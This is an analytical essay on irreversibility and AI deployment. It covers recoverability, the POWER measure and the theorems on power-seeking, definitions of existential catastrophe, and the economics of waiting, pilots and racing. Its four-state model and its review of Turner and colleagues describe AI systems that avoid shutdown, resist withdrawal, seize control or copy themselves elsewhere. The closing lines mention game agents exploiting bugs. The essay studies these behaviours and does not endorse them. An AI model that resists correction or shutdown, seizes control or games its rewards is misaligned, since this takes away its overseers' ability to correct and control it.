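A definition from Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, captures this by using reward instead of states. Suppose an agent follows some policy π, perhaps a terrible one, until time t and then switches to the best policy. Let V(π, t) be the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V(best, t) be the same quantity for an agent that followed the best policy all along. The environment is *recoverable* if

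the largest value of |V(best, t) − V(π, t)| over all policies π goes to 0 as t grows

A *trap* is a part of the environment from which no policy can regain the lost reward. Recoverability differs from *ergodicity*, which, as Leike and colleagues use the term, requires the agent to be able to return to a starting state. The rebuilt city has regained the lost reward but has not returned to its starting state.

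The condition matters because agents that learn by trial and error must be able to recover from their errors. Leike and colleagues measure an agent's *regret*, which is how much less total reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start and followed the best policy. They prove that their agent's average regret per step shrinks towards zero if the environment is recoverable and the discounting is suitable. If the environment has traps, worst-case regret grows in proportion to time.

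They also warn about a weaker standard, which requires only that the agent eventually acts as well as its situation allows. A trapped agent meets this standard automatically, because all its actions are equally bad and it has no better option. By this standard, humanity would be acting optimally in CATASTROPHE. An agent that is certain to meet the standard in every environment also has to explore every trap, in case one leads to a high reward.

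Whether a loss counts as recoverable also depends on how heavily one discounts the future. Suppose the AI in ENTRENCHED could never discard humanity and had a one in 1,000 chance of releasing it in each period. Humanity would then be certain to return to SUPERVISED eventually, and we assume it stays there. Let each supervised period be worth 1 and every other period 0. If each period counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the future from ENTRENCHED is worth 9 per cent of permanent supervision, which makes ENTRENCHED close to a trap. If each period counts for 0.01 per cent less, that future is worth 91 per cent, and ENTRENCHED is better described as a delay.

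### Averaging over many goals

Recoverability depends on a single reward, but people disagree about what is worth having, and designers may not know what goal a future AI system will have. One response is to average over many possible goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a goal assigns a reward R to every state, and V* is the highest discounted total of rewards that any policy can achieve from a given state. The measure, which the paper calls POWER, is

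POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over all goals of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. The subtraction leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there picks the better one and averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, it averages n/(n + 1), so a second option adds 1/6 but an eleventh adds less than 1/100.

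POWER is also closely related to irreversibility. Turner and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of two states differs by at most 1 − γ if the agent can move from either one to the other in one step with certainty. This limit is close to 0 for a patient agent, whose discount factor γ is close to 1. If a move with a certain outcome lowers POWER by more than the limit, no single action is sure to undo it.

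*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops the measure for policies that are in charge only for an initial period. Under its assumptions, the value of such a policy depends on a trade-off between average early reward and POWER.

These researchers had AI agents in mind, not civilisations, but for illustration one can treat humanity as the agent in the four-state model and keep the probabilities assumed earlier for the AI's behaviour. The second column of the table gives relative reachability with SUPERVISED as the baseline. The third gives POWER for random goals as γ approaches 1. The fourth gives the highest expected value humanity can achieve if its only goal is lasting safety, with safety worth 1 and catastrophe worth 0.

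| State | Average reachability lost | POWER, random goals | Best expected value, one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| DEPENDENT | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| ENTRENCHED | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| CATASTROPHE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

In DEPENDENT, the average loss in the second column is a quarter of 3/11, because the chance of reaching SUPERVISED has fallen from 1 to 8/11 and humanity can still reach the other three states with certainty if it tries.

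All three measures rank the states in the same order, but relative reachability and POWER have a serious defect. Suppose humanity could renounce extending AI authority and so remain in SUPERVISED for ever. It would lose access to three of the four states, for a penalty of 0.75, and its POWER would fall to 0.50, the same scores as for catastrophe. This happens because relative reachability gives the ability to go extinct as much weight as the ability to survive, and POWER averages over random goals, half of which are better served by extinction than by supervision.

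Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, since people value access to some much more than to others. If SUPERVISED gets all the weight, the reachability lost is 0, 3/11, 10/11 and 1, the same as the losses in the last column. Turner and colleagues likewise note that POWER depends on the distribution of goals.

### What the theorems about power show

Turner and colleagues mainly wanted to study what AI agents would tend to do. They prove that, for most goals, a state has at least as much POWER as another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's with the states relabelled. "Most" means that, for any beliefs about the agent's goal, if we shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many shuffles give more POWER to the state with more options as give more to the other. They also prove that moving towards more options tends to be optimal. Shutdown usually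 leaves an agent with a single state, so for most goals, in this sense, the best policy avoids it. They conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, which would give AI systems a reason to destroy humanity's options.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems do not support the conclusion that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems concern an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever those are. An agent that wants to help people or save the whales also does better with more options. Wanting more options does not imply wanting them enough to cause a catastrophe.

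Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. Either designers could then remove the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

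His remaining objection is that training does not pick an AI system's goals by shuffling rewards, so the number of bad shuffles is weak evidence of how likely a bad system is. Similarly, someone who values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out a robber.

These objections weaken the prediction but do not show that AI systems are safe. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether their results for optimal policies extend to trained systems. Thorstad's optimism about training rests partly on GPT-4o, an older language model, which answered no when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what a more capable model would do with real power. POWER can still serve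 as a measure of lost options, because Thorstad disputes the inference that an agent with a use for power will seek it at any cost.

Dreamland, however, poses a problem for these measures. Suppose a modeller describes CATASTROPHE as 97 states instead of one, with the weather moving the ruins through all of them in an endless cycle. The model now has 100 states, and extinction puts only three of them out of reach, so the average reachability lost falls from 0.75 to 0.03. Adding these states does not distort POWER in this way, because nobody chooses among the ruins and their rewards average out. Dreamland does distort it, because the agent there has many choices that make no real difference. To measure a loss of options, one first has to decide which differences between options matter.

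### Defining existential catastrophe

Writers on existential risk make that decision by considering how good humanity's future could be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. *Are existential risks just about humanity* gives Toby Ord's shorter version, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord does not mean to exclude other animals or humanity's successors, and he deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines potential.

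If potential is the value of the best future still attainable, "attainable" can mean at least three things, which match definitions from earlier sections. It may mean that some path leads to that future, that humanity's best strategy achieves that value on average, or that humanity can guarantee that value.

| State | Best possible path | Best strategy, on average | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
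| SUPERVISED | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DEPENDENT | 1 | 8/11 | 0 |
| ENTRENCHED | 1 | 1/11 | 0 |
| CATASTROPHE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the reading in the middle distinguishes all four states, and the word "potential" has that meaning from here on.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) compares the main alternative definitions of existential catastrophe. She argues that it shouldn't be defined as human extinction, because human extinction is inevitable in the very long run and would not necessarily be bad if equally intelligent and sentient successors replaced us. "Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" is better but leaves out permanent totalitarian rule and a collapse from which advanced civilisation never recovers. She therefore considers definitions that cover any event about as bad as premature extinction.

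One could define an existential catastrophe by what actually follows, as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Nobody could then be sure at the time that one had happened. A world dictatorship that looked permanent might collapse after a decade, and in the four-state model, whether entering ENTRENCHED had been a catastrophe would depend on whether the AI later gave up control. Greaves also worries about false positives. If helping somebody across the road led, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent tyranny a century later, this definition would count the help as an existential catastrophe.

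Most of the harm of an early extinction or a permanent tyranny lies in the centuries that follow, so counting only the harm contained in the event itself would exclude the cases the definition is meant to cover.

Given these problems, it is natural to judge an event by its expected consequences. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had already proposed a definition of this kind, which commenters summarise as the loss of most expected value. Its counterpart is existential hope, the chance of something extremely good happening. An unexpected release from ENTRENCHED would count as extremely good, since it would raise expected value from 1/11 to 1 if humanity then kept supervision.

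Greaves adds that one has to separate an event's effects from what it is evidence of. Towns that fear floods build barriers, so news of a barrier may be a bad sign for a town even though the barrier protects it. Ordinary updating on the news mixes the barrier's effect with the evidence about flood risk. She favours *imaging*, which shifts the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the event happens. This keeps other facts, such as the height of the river, as close to unchanged as possible.

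### When potential and expected value disagree

Greaves suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that the two kinds of definition are equivalent on the best understanding of potential. But they can differ if potential is defined by what humanity could achieve with its best strategy, and expected value by what humanity is likely to do.

Suppose everyone knows that humanity will extend AI authority exactly once, withdraw it immediately, and afterwards keep supervision whenever it has it. The expected value of the future is 8/11 in SUPERVISED, before the extension, and still 8/11 after the world enters DEPENDENT, because everyone had already taken the step into account. But the step reduces potential by 3/11, since until then humanity could have kept supervision and been certain of safety.

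If humanity only might extend its authority once, with probability q, expected value in SUPERVISED is 1 − 3q/11.

| Chance of extending authority (q) | Expected value in SUPERVISED | Expected value lost by extending | Potential lost by extending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |

The more predictable a mistake is, the less expected value it destroys when it happens, because expected value already fell when the mistake became likely, perhaps at an election or when a treaty failed. The baseline in relative reachability creates the same problem, since an action counts as destroying nothing if the same thing would have happened anyway.

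In the earlier extreme case, where humanity extends AI authority again after every escape, expected value is 0 in every state, so even the last step into CATASTROPHE loses no expected value. But humanity could still choose to be safe until it first extends AI authority. A definition under which nothing is lost in this case would be a poor guide for anyone who hopes to change humanity's mind.

Potential can also overstate a loss, because humanity's best strategy may be one that nobody will follow. If safety required every government to trust its rivals for ten thousand years, losing that option would greatly reduce potential but barely change what is likely to happen. Potential is therefore more useful for judging what a decision makes impossible, while expected value is a better guide to how worried to be.

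Whether a loss is large enough to count also depends on the baseline. Entering DEPENDENT reduces expected value by at most 27 per cent, which is not "most" of it. Moving on to ENTRENCHED removes seven-eighths of what remained, so that step qualifies. The final step to CATASTROPHE removes all the remaining value, but that is only about a tenth of the original. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter similarly doubted that a second event should count as a catastrophe when it closes off a possibility that carried much of the remaining expected value. Another replied that this is exactly the kind of case Bostrom has in mind, because a small chance of settling the galaxy may carry much of our expected value.

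### Good lock-in and the choice of values

If humanity permanently renounced extending AI authority, the world could never leave SUPERVISED, which would be an extreme case of lock-in. Potential would still stay at 1, and expected value would rise if humanity might otherwise have extended AI authority. Lock-in is good in this sense when it removes options but keeps or increases value. A constitution that somehow made slavery permanently impossible would be another example.

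The result depends on the values used in the calculation. Suppose the renunciation also meant giving up discoveries that only AI systems with authority of their own could make, so that the future would be worth 0.95 instead of 1. Potential would fall by 5 per cent, but expected value would still rise if the chance of humanity extending its authority once were above about 18 per cent, because the risk would then reduce expected value by more than losing the discoveries would. People who agreed on all these numbers could still disagree about the renunciation if some trusted humanity to follow its best strategy and others didn't.

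People may also disagree on the numbers. Greaves notes that it is controversial whether extinction would be enormously bad. The answer may depend on whether it is good to create additional happy people, how much more suffering matters than happiness, and how humans treat other animals. Anyone who thinks extinction would not be very bad needs a different benchmark for existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values, and recommends studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition complained that it "just transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'".

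Counting states also relies on a value judgement, because it gives every state equal weight, and so it scores permanent safety and extinction the same. People with different values can still agree that a step makes a named condition, such as human supervision, impossible to reach. But they need values to judge whether one such loss is worse than another.

Averaging over several value systems, as POWER averages over goals, is a possible compromise. But it optimistically assumes that the agent follows the best policy for each goal, as if the agent will know which goal is right before it has to choose. Keeping options open for the sake of better values helps only if people go on to learn which values are better.

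### Futures between the best and the worst

Giving every future a value of either 1 or 0 also makes existential catastrophe look like the only thing that matters. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, calls the real-world version of this view *Dichotomy*. On this view, the future's value will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high level, and nothing people do can give it any other value. If so, altruists who care about the long term should follow Bostrom's *Maxipok* principle and maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

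*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against both with an example. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less good at all later times. Without the government, the expected value is 0.99. With it, the expected value is 0.95. The change has two parts:

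(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the future worse if catastrophe is avoided. Maxipok counts only the first part, so it recommends the government.

The essay considers three defences of Dichotomy and raises an objection to each. The first is that any reasonably good civilisation may eventually become nearly ideal. But people might never discover what is good, or might discover it and not care, and a dictator could even avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The second is that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would approach. But badness seems to have no similar limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are. The third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, which would make every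 other future nearly worthless by comparison. The essay takes no position on this, but notes that different groups might divide the resources of space. If a third went to the best use, the future would have about a third of the best possible value, which Dichotomy rules out.

The essay also argues that someone uncertain between Dichotomy and a smooth spread of outcomes should, on average, expect a spread. It concedes that Dichotomy might still dominate the average, because the stakes might be much higher if it were true. But it replies that the same reasoning would let ever more extreme theories dominate in turn, until the expected value was no longer finite.

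The case against Maxipok also depends on non-catastrophic effects lasting a long time. In the example, if the value of the future is spread evenly over time, the world government is the worse choice only if its harm lasts for more than a fifth of civilisation's lifetime. If the harm ended after a tenth of that time, it would reduce the future's value by 0.5 per cent, less than the 1 per cent risk the government removed. The essay considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and it counts merely entering the "basin of attraction" of a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely to leave as lock-in. It relies on the arguments described earlier about AI-enforced institutions and defensible star systems, and offers no calculation.

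Bostrom's definition requires the loss of potential to be drastic, so a permanent loss of 5 per cent would not be an existential catastrophe. The essay proposes a broader category, *grand challenges*, for events where the decisions made about them change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The decision to extend AI authority would meet that threshold even if it added only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe to an otherwise safe future.

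## How irreversibility changes the decision to deploy

The measures of lost options and lost value compare taking a step with not taking it. Somebody deciding whether to deploy an AI system can usually also wait and decide later, when people know more. Economists worked out the value of being able to wait for a different problem, whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a positive expected value does not by itself justify taking an irreversible step now if better information will arrive later. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. The argument holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average outcome, because waiting lets the planner avoid a step that could not be undone if the news turned out to be bad.

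### A two-period example

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system is harmless with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. In each of two periods it brings a gain of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 30 if it is harmful. Nobody can withdraw the system after deploying it. Everyone learns the truth after the first period, whether or not anyone has deployed the system. The expected values are:

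- Deploy now: 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4
- Wait, learn the truth, and deploy only a harmless system: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- Wait, learn nothing, and deploy anyway: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Deploying now has a positive expected value, but waiting to learn the truth is worth twice as much. The third figure helps to calculate the *quasi-option value*, which is the value of what people will learn if they postpone an irreversible step. Here it is 8 − 2 = 6. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, explains that this reasoning requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

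Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment uses a different option value, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how it relates to the quasi-option value. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the value of the right to postpone, compared with having to choose now or never. If society had to choose now or never, it would deploy and expect 4. With the right to wait it can expect 8, so the right is worth 4. Society gives up the same amount of potential, in the earlier sense, by deploying at once. The Dixit-Pindyck value is smaller than the quasi-option value because it subtracts the expected gain of 2 that society forgoes in the first period by waiting.

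In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) argues that systems designed to maximise expected value give too little weight to quasi-option value and commit too early. But every figure in the example is an expected value, and choosing the largest gives the right answer. The mistake is to compare deploying now only with never deploying, which leaves out the best choice.

If society could withdraw the system, deploying now would be worth 10 (2 in the first period and 8 in the second) and would beat waiting. With an irreversible system, deploying now is therefore best only if the probability of harm is below about 14 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a reversible one.

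Real cases often fall between full reversibility and full irreversibility. Let k be the probability that society could withdraw the system if it turned out to be harmful. Deploying now is worth 4 + 6k, so it beats waiting only if k is above two-thirds. Because k covers only harmful systems, it can differ from the AI's overall chance of accepting withdrawal. If the AI would always accept withdrawal when harmless and always resist it when harmful, that overall chance would be 80 per cent, but k would be zero.

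### If only deployment reveals the truth

Waiting does well in the example because society learns whether the system is harmful even without deploying it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" and point out that Arrow and Fisher's original model assumed it. Suppose instead that society can learn this only by deploying the system. If it waits, it knows no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting is worth 2 and its quasi-option value is zero.

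| | Time reveals the truth | Only deployment reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Society cannot withdraw the system | deploy 4, wait 8 | deploy 4, wait 2 |
| Society can withdraw the system | deploy 10, wait 8 | deploy 10, wait 2 |

A small trial may be better than either choice. Suppose full deployment is irreversible, but society can use the system for 5 per cent of its intended purposes for one period and then withdraw it. The trial has an expected gain of 0.1. If it reveals whether the system is harmful, society can then fully deploy only a harmless one. This raises the expected gain by 8, to 8.1.

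A less informative trial is worth less. If it exposes a harmful system with probability s, and society deploys whenever the trial finds nothing, the total is 2.1 + 6s. This beats immediate full deployment if s is above about 32 per cent. The trial's effects also have to be small. If even a limited trial of a harmful system could cause the full loss of 30, perhaps because the system could copy itself elsewhere, the trial would be worth only 2.4 even if it revealed whether the system was harmful.

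*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models the same three choices for a company adopting AI. A company that waits can watch the technology improve but learns nothing about using it in its own organisation. A pilot provides that knowledge at limited cost. In the model, the pilot has value only because it changes what the company can do when it later decides whether to deploy.

### Two models of AI adoption

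Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI disagree about whether to slow its adoption, mainly because they make different assumptions about learning.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which using it does more harm than good. Some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Society does not know whether a disaster is coming, but becomes more optimistic with every year without one. It learns at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

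A sector should switch when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being trapped × loss if trapped

In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will eventually occur. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The right side of the inequality therefore starts at 0.5 per cent of the loss each year. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and to speed up adoption as confidence grows that none is coming. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year.

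A better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with its abilities. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In a sector where both technologies now produce the same output and the damage would be three times that output, the model's assumptions imply that the loss from being trapped equals about 193 years of current output at the lower growth rate and 1,050 years at the higher one.

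These figures depend heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 per cent, barely above the higher growth rate. At 5 per cent, the loss of 1,050 years of output would shrink to 200. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output should also switch sooner, not later, if the technology grows faster. Their case for gradual adoption is therefore more robust than the figure of 60 years.

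They also find that private companies adopt the new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes on each sector could correct this. A regulator without enough information to set such taxes could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it seemed safe enough.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn about harms by using AI. In this model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share of activity that uses AI, so using it in 30 per cent of activity gives a 30 per cent chance of discovering the harm.

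When adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt AI everywhere or nowhere. With the gains and losses of the earlier example, full adoption is best if the probability of harm is below 40 per cent. Between 25 and 40 per cent, the planner expects a loss in the first period but adopts anyway to learn whether AI is harmful.

When adoption is irreversible, wider use makes a harmful technology easier to detect but leaves more of society unable to abandon it. In the example, where the probability of harm is 20 per cent, the best choice is to adopt AI in two-thirds of activity, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for full adoption and 2 for waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already warned that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible.

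Partial adoption can be worthwhile even when the expected value in each period is slightly negative, as long as the probability of harm is no more than about 29 per cent. The formulas in Gans's 2024 draft give higher limits, 67 per cent for reversible adoption and 33 per cent for irreversible adoption, but at those probabilities adoption produces a loss on average. These errors do not affect the draft's main conclusion that learning by using AI generally favours faster adoption. The version published in 2025 reaches the same conclusion.

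Gans attributes his disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman to their assumption that society learns at the same rate however little AI it uses, which he calls "lab learning". Acemoglu and Lensman consider the assumption reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they leave the effects of experimentation to future work. Neither this assumption nor the alternative, that learning depends on use, fits every harm. Laboratory tests might show that a chatbot gives students wrong answers, but not how schools will change once every student has one. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

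Gans's model mostly concerns harms that leave society able to respond. Learning by deploying has much less value if the harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of control, because nobody could then use what the deployment revealed.

### Speed limits

A regulator may not know how a developer learns, or how much the developer cares about harm to others. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this problem in a model where people learn both by waiting and by expanding the technology. The developer can expand its technology or pause, but cannot shrink it. It may know more than the regulator, and it gains disproportionately from good outcomes or suffers less than society from bad ones.

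One recommended policy is an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far a technology may expand in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. For example, a regulator might allow a system into 10 per cent of hospitals this year and 30 per cent next year if no problems emerge. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

A developer may choose to stay below the speed limit. Because it is more willing than society to gamble, any reason strong enough to make it hold back is also strong enough for society to want it to. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit therefore does at least as well, on average, as direct control by the regulator, whatever the developer knows. No other policy has a better guaranteed minimum. They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never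 has reason to replace later.

The theorem does not determine how high the caps should be, which still depends on the probabilities and losses in the earlier example. It also assumes a single developer, so the guarantee does not cover the actions of a competitor who is outside the regulator's reach and can expand without limit.

### When waiting is also irreversible

In the two-period example, a society that waits loses only one period of gains. But waiting can also close off options, because a rival may deploy first or the opportunity may disappear. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a similar exercise about climate policy, in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for a better estimate of how sensitive the climate is. If the irreversible damage during the wait is large enough, acting now is better despite the lost information.

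To include a rival in the example, suppose that if society waits, a rival deploys a system of its own at once with probability r, and nobody can withdraw it. Suppose also that deploying now would prevent this. If R is what the rival's deployment is worth to society, waiting is worth

8(1 − r) + rR

Deploying now is still worth 4. The next table shows how likely the rival must be to deploy before waiting is no longer the better choice.

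| What happens if society waits too long | R | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys an equally safe system | 4 | r is below 1 |
| The opportunity disappears and nobody deploys | 0 | r is below 1/2 |
| The rival's system has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful | −4 | r is below 1/3 |

The argument "if we don't, they will" is incomplete without an estimate of how much worse the rival's system would be. If that system would be just as safe, society never does worse by waiting. The argument also works only if deploying first would stop the rival. If the rival would deploy anyway and do the same damage, that damage counts equally against both choices and gives no reason to hurry.

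A company may calculate differently, because it earns nothing from a rival's success. Suppose r is 0.6 and the rival's system is equally safe. Even if the company counts every gain and loss from its own system, waiting is worth only 3.2 to the company, so it deploys. Society would prefer the company to wait, because waiting is worth 5.6 to society. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this contest for the prize from two other pressures to move quickly: developers are impatient, and they do not bear all the danger they create.

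The probability r may also depend on whether the rival can see that the other side is waiting. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop permanently. Further progress increases a company's profits but risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits forever. Up to some point, each company wants to continue whatever the other does. After that, each wants to stop only if the other does too.

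If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither races past the point where both prefer to stop, because a company that stops can rely on its rival to follow. Both may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels slowly enough, or if each strongly suspects that its rival will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can make matters worse, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' profits, so even a race that ends where both companies prefer to stop may have gone too far for everyone else.

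Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the rival more simply, as a limit on how long a leading developer can delay. In this model, waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer rather than revealing whether it is harmful, and nobody knows how productive their work will be. Without protection, the most advanced system would carry about 57 times a proposed limit on monthly catastrophe risk. Safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times, which would take at least 17 months with all the developer's computing power. The developer has 30 months: 18 for development at full speed and 12 more before a rival could catch up. It can meet both the risk limit and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

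This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the developer also needs computing power to build the system. Gan describes a plan that does safety research first and then repeats the normal course of development. Because the available computing power keeps growing, a year's delay reduces the share needed for development from half to an eighth, which leaves more for safety. At the lowest productivity at which one version of this plan meets both limits, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. These numbers come from a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of how well safety research works.

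Waiting can lead to irreversible harm even without a rival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Damon Binder, compares the danger of launching a superintelligent system with the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. Delaying another year is worthwhile if the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch is larger than the chance of a disaster from other causes during that year. For example, suppose a launch now has a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year, and other dangers carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. The best time to launch is then in eight years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 9 per cent.

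Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that ordinary deaths should also count against delay, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. If people alive today could expect another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it would increase their life expectancy even if it had a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. When safety research can reduce the risk, Bostrom finds that some delay is often better, usually less than ten years. If that research is very slow, he finds that an early launch is better because waiting achieves little, unless the initial risk is extremely high.

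In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. The pause might let researchers study the actual system, but it would come when a rival could be closest to deploying its own.

Bostrom's calculation includes only the interests of people who are already alive. In 2003, he showed that very long delays could be justified if future generations also count and the delay makes extinction less likely. On that view, delaying by a century would give up only a small part of a future that might last millions of years, while a failed launch could lose all of it. The gain of 10 and the loss of 30 in the two-period example therefore depend on a decision about whose lives to include.

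## What follows if the set of choices is not fixed

In the two-period example, waiting was the best choice until a small trial became possible. Every definition in the earlier sections also depends on what its author included. Each assumes a fixed list of the states, the agents, the moves open to each agent in each state, and the result of every combination of moves. But people invent things and form unexpected alliances, and AI systems can do tasks in ways their designers never considered.

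### Two additions to the four-state model

Suppose engineers discover an *override*, a new move for humanity in DEPENDENT that leads to SUPERVISED whatever the AI does at the same time. The backward procedure still adds ENTRENCHED to the unsafe set in its first round, because humanity can only wait there. It no longer adds DEPENDENT, because the AI has no dangerous reply to the override. Humanity is now safe in both SUPERVISED and DEPENDENT, and the point of no return is the step into ENTRENCHED.

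Humanity would have to use the override before it saw any need to. In DEPENDENT, humanity and the AI choose at the same time, so if humanity continues as usual while the AI resists, the next state is ENTRENCHED, which has no override. Humanity keeps its guarantee only if it overrides at the first step after each extension of authority, and would lose that guarantee by saving the override for emergencies.

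Suppose instead that the AI has an unnoticed move in SUPERVISED, *seizure*, which leads to ENTRENCHED whatever humanity does. The procedure adds ENTRENCHED in the first round, then SUPERVISED and DEPENDENT in the second, which leaves no safe state. Humanity therefore never had a guarantee, so there is no particular step at which it lost one.

| Version of the model | Safe region | Point of no return |
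|---|---|---|
| Original | SUPERVISED | the step into DEPENDENT |
| With the override | SUPERVISED and DEPENDENT | the step into ENTRENCHED |
| With seizure | empty | none |
| With both | empty | none |

The override is no help in the last row, because it only returns the world to SUPERVISED, where the AI can seize power.

### The rule on extra moves

Both results follow from a general rule, which assumes that new moves leave the results of the old ones unchanged. If a group wants to prevent a catastrophe, giving it extra moves either enlarges its safe region or leaves it the same, while giving extra moves to anyone else either shrinks that region or leaves it the same.

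To prove the first half, take any state that was safe before the group gained its new moves. From that state, the group had a strategy that prevented the catastrophe whatever the others did, and it can still follow that strategy. If it does, nobody plays a new move, so events can unfold only as they could before. The catastrophe therefore never happens, and the state is still safe.

For the second half, suppose the other agents gain moves, and take any state that is safe afterwards. From that state, the group has a strategy that works against everything the others can now do, including using only their old moves. The same strategy would have worked before they gained the new moves, so the state was already safe, and the extra moves made no new state safe.

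A similar argument covers claims about paths. New moves add paths and remove none, whoever gains them.

| Claim | If humanity gains a move | If the AI gains a move |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity can prevent the catastrophe | stays true | may become false |
| Humanity cannot prevent the catastrophe | may become false | stays true |
| The catastrophe is inevitable | may become false | may become false |
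| Some feature is strictly locked in | may become false | may become false |
| The catastrophe is possible | stays true | stays true |

Anyone who says humanity can still prevent a catastrophe is therefore claiming to have overlooked no important AI move, and anyone who says it is too late is claiming the same about human moves. Strict lock-in is the hardest to establish, because an overlooked move by any actor could refute it.

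AI systems have found overlooked moves even in small, closed worlds. Some systems trained to play video games learned to score points by exploiting bugs.

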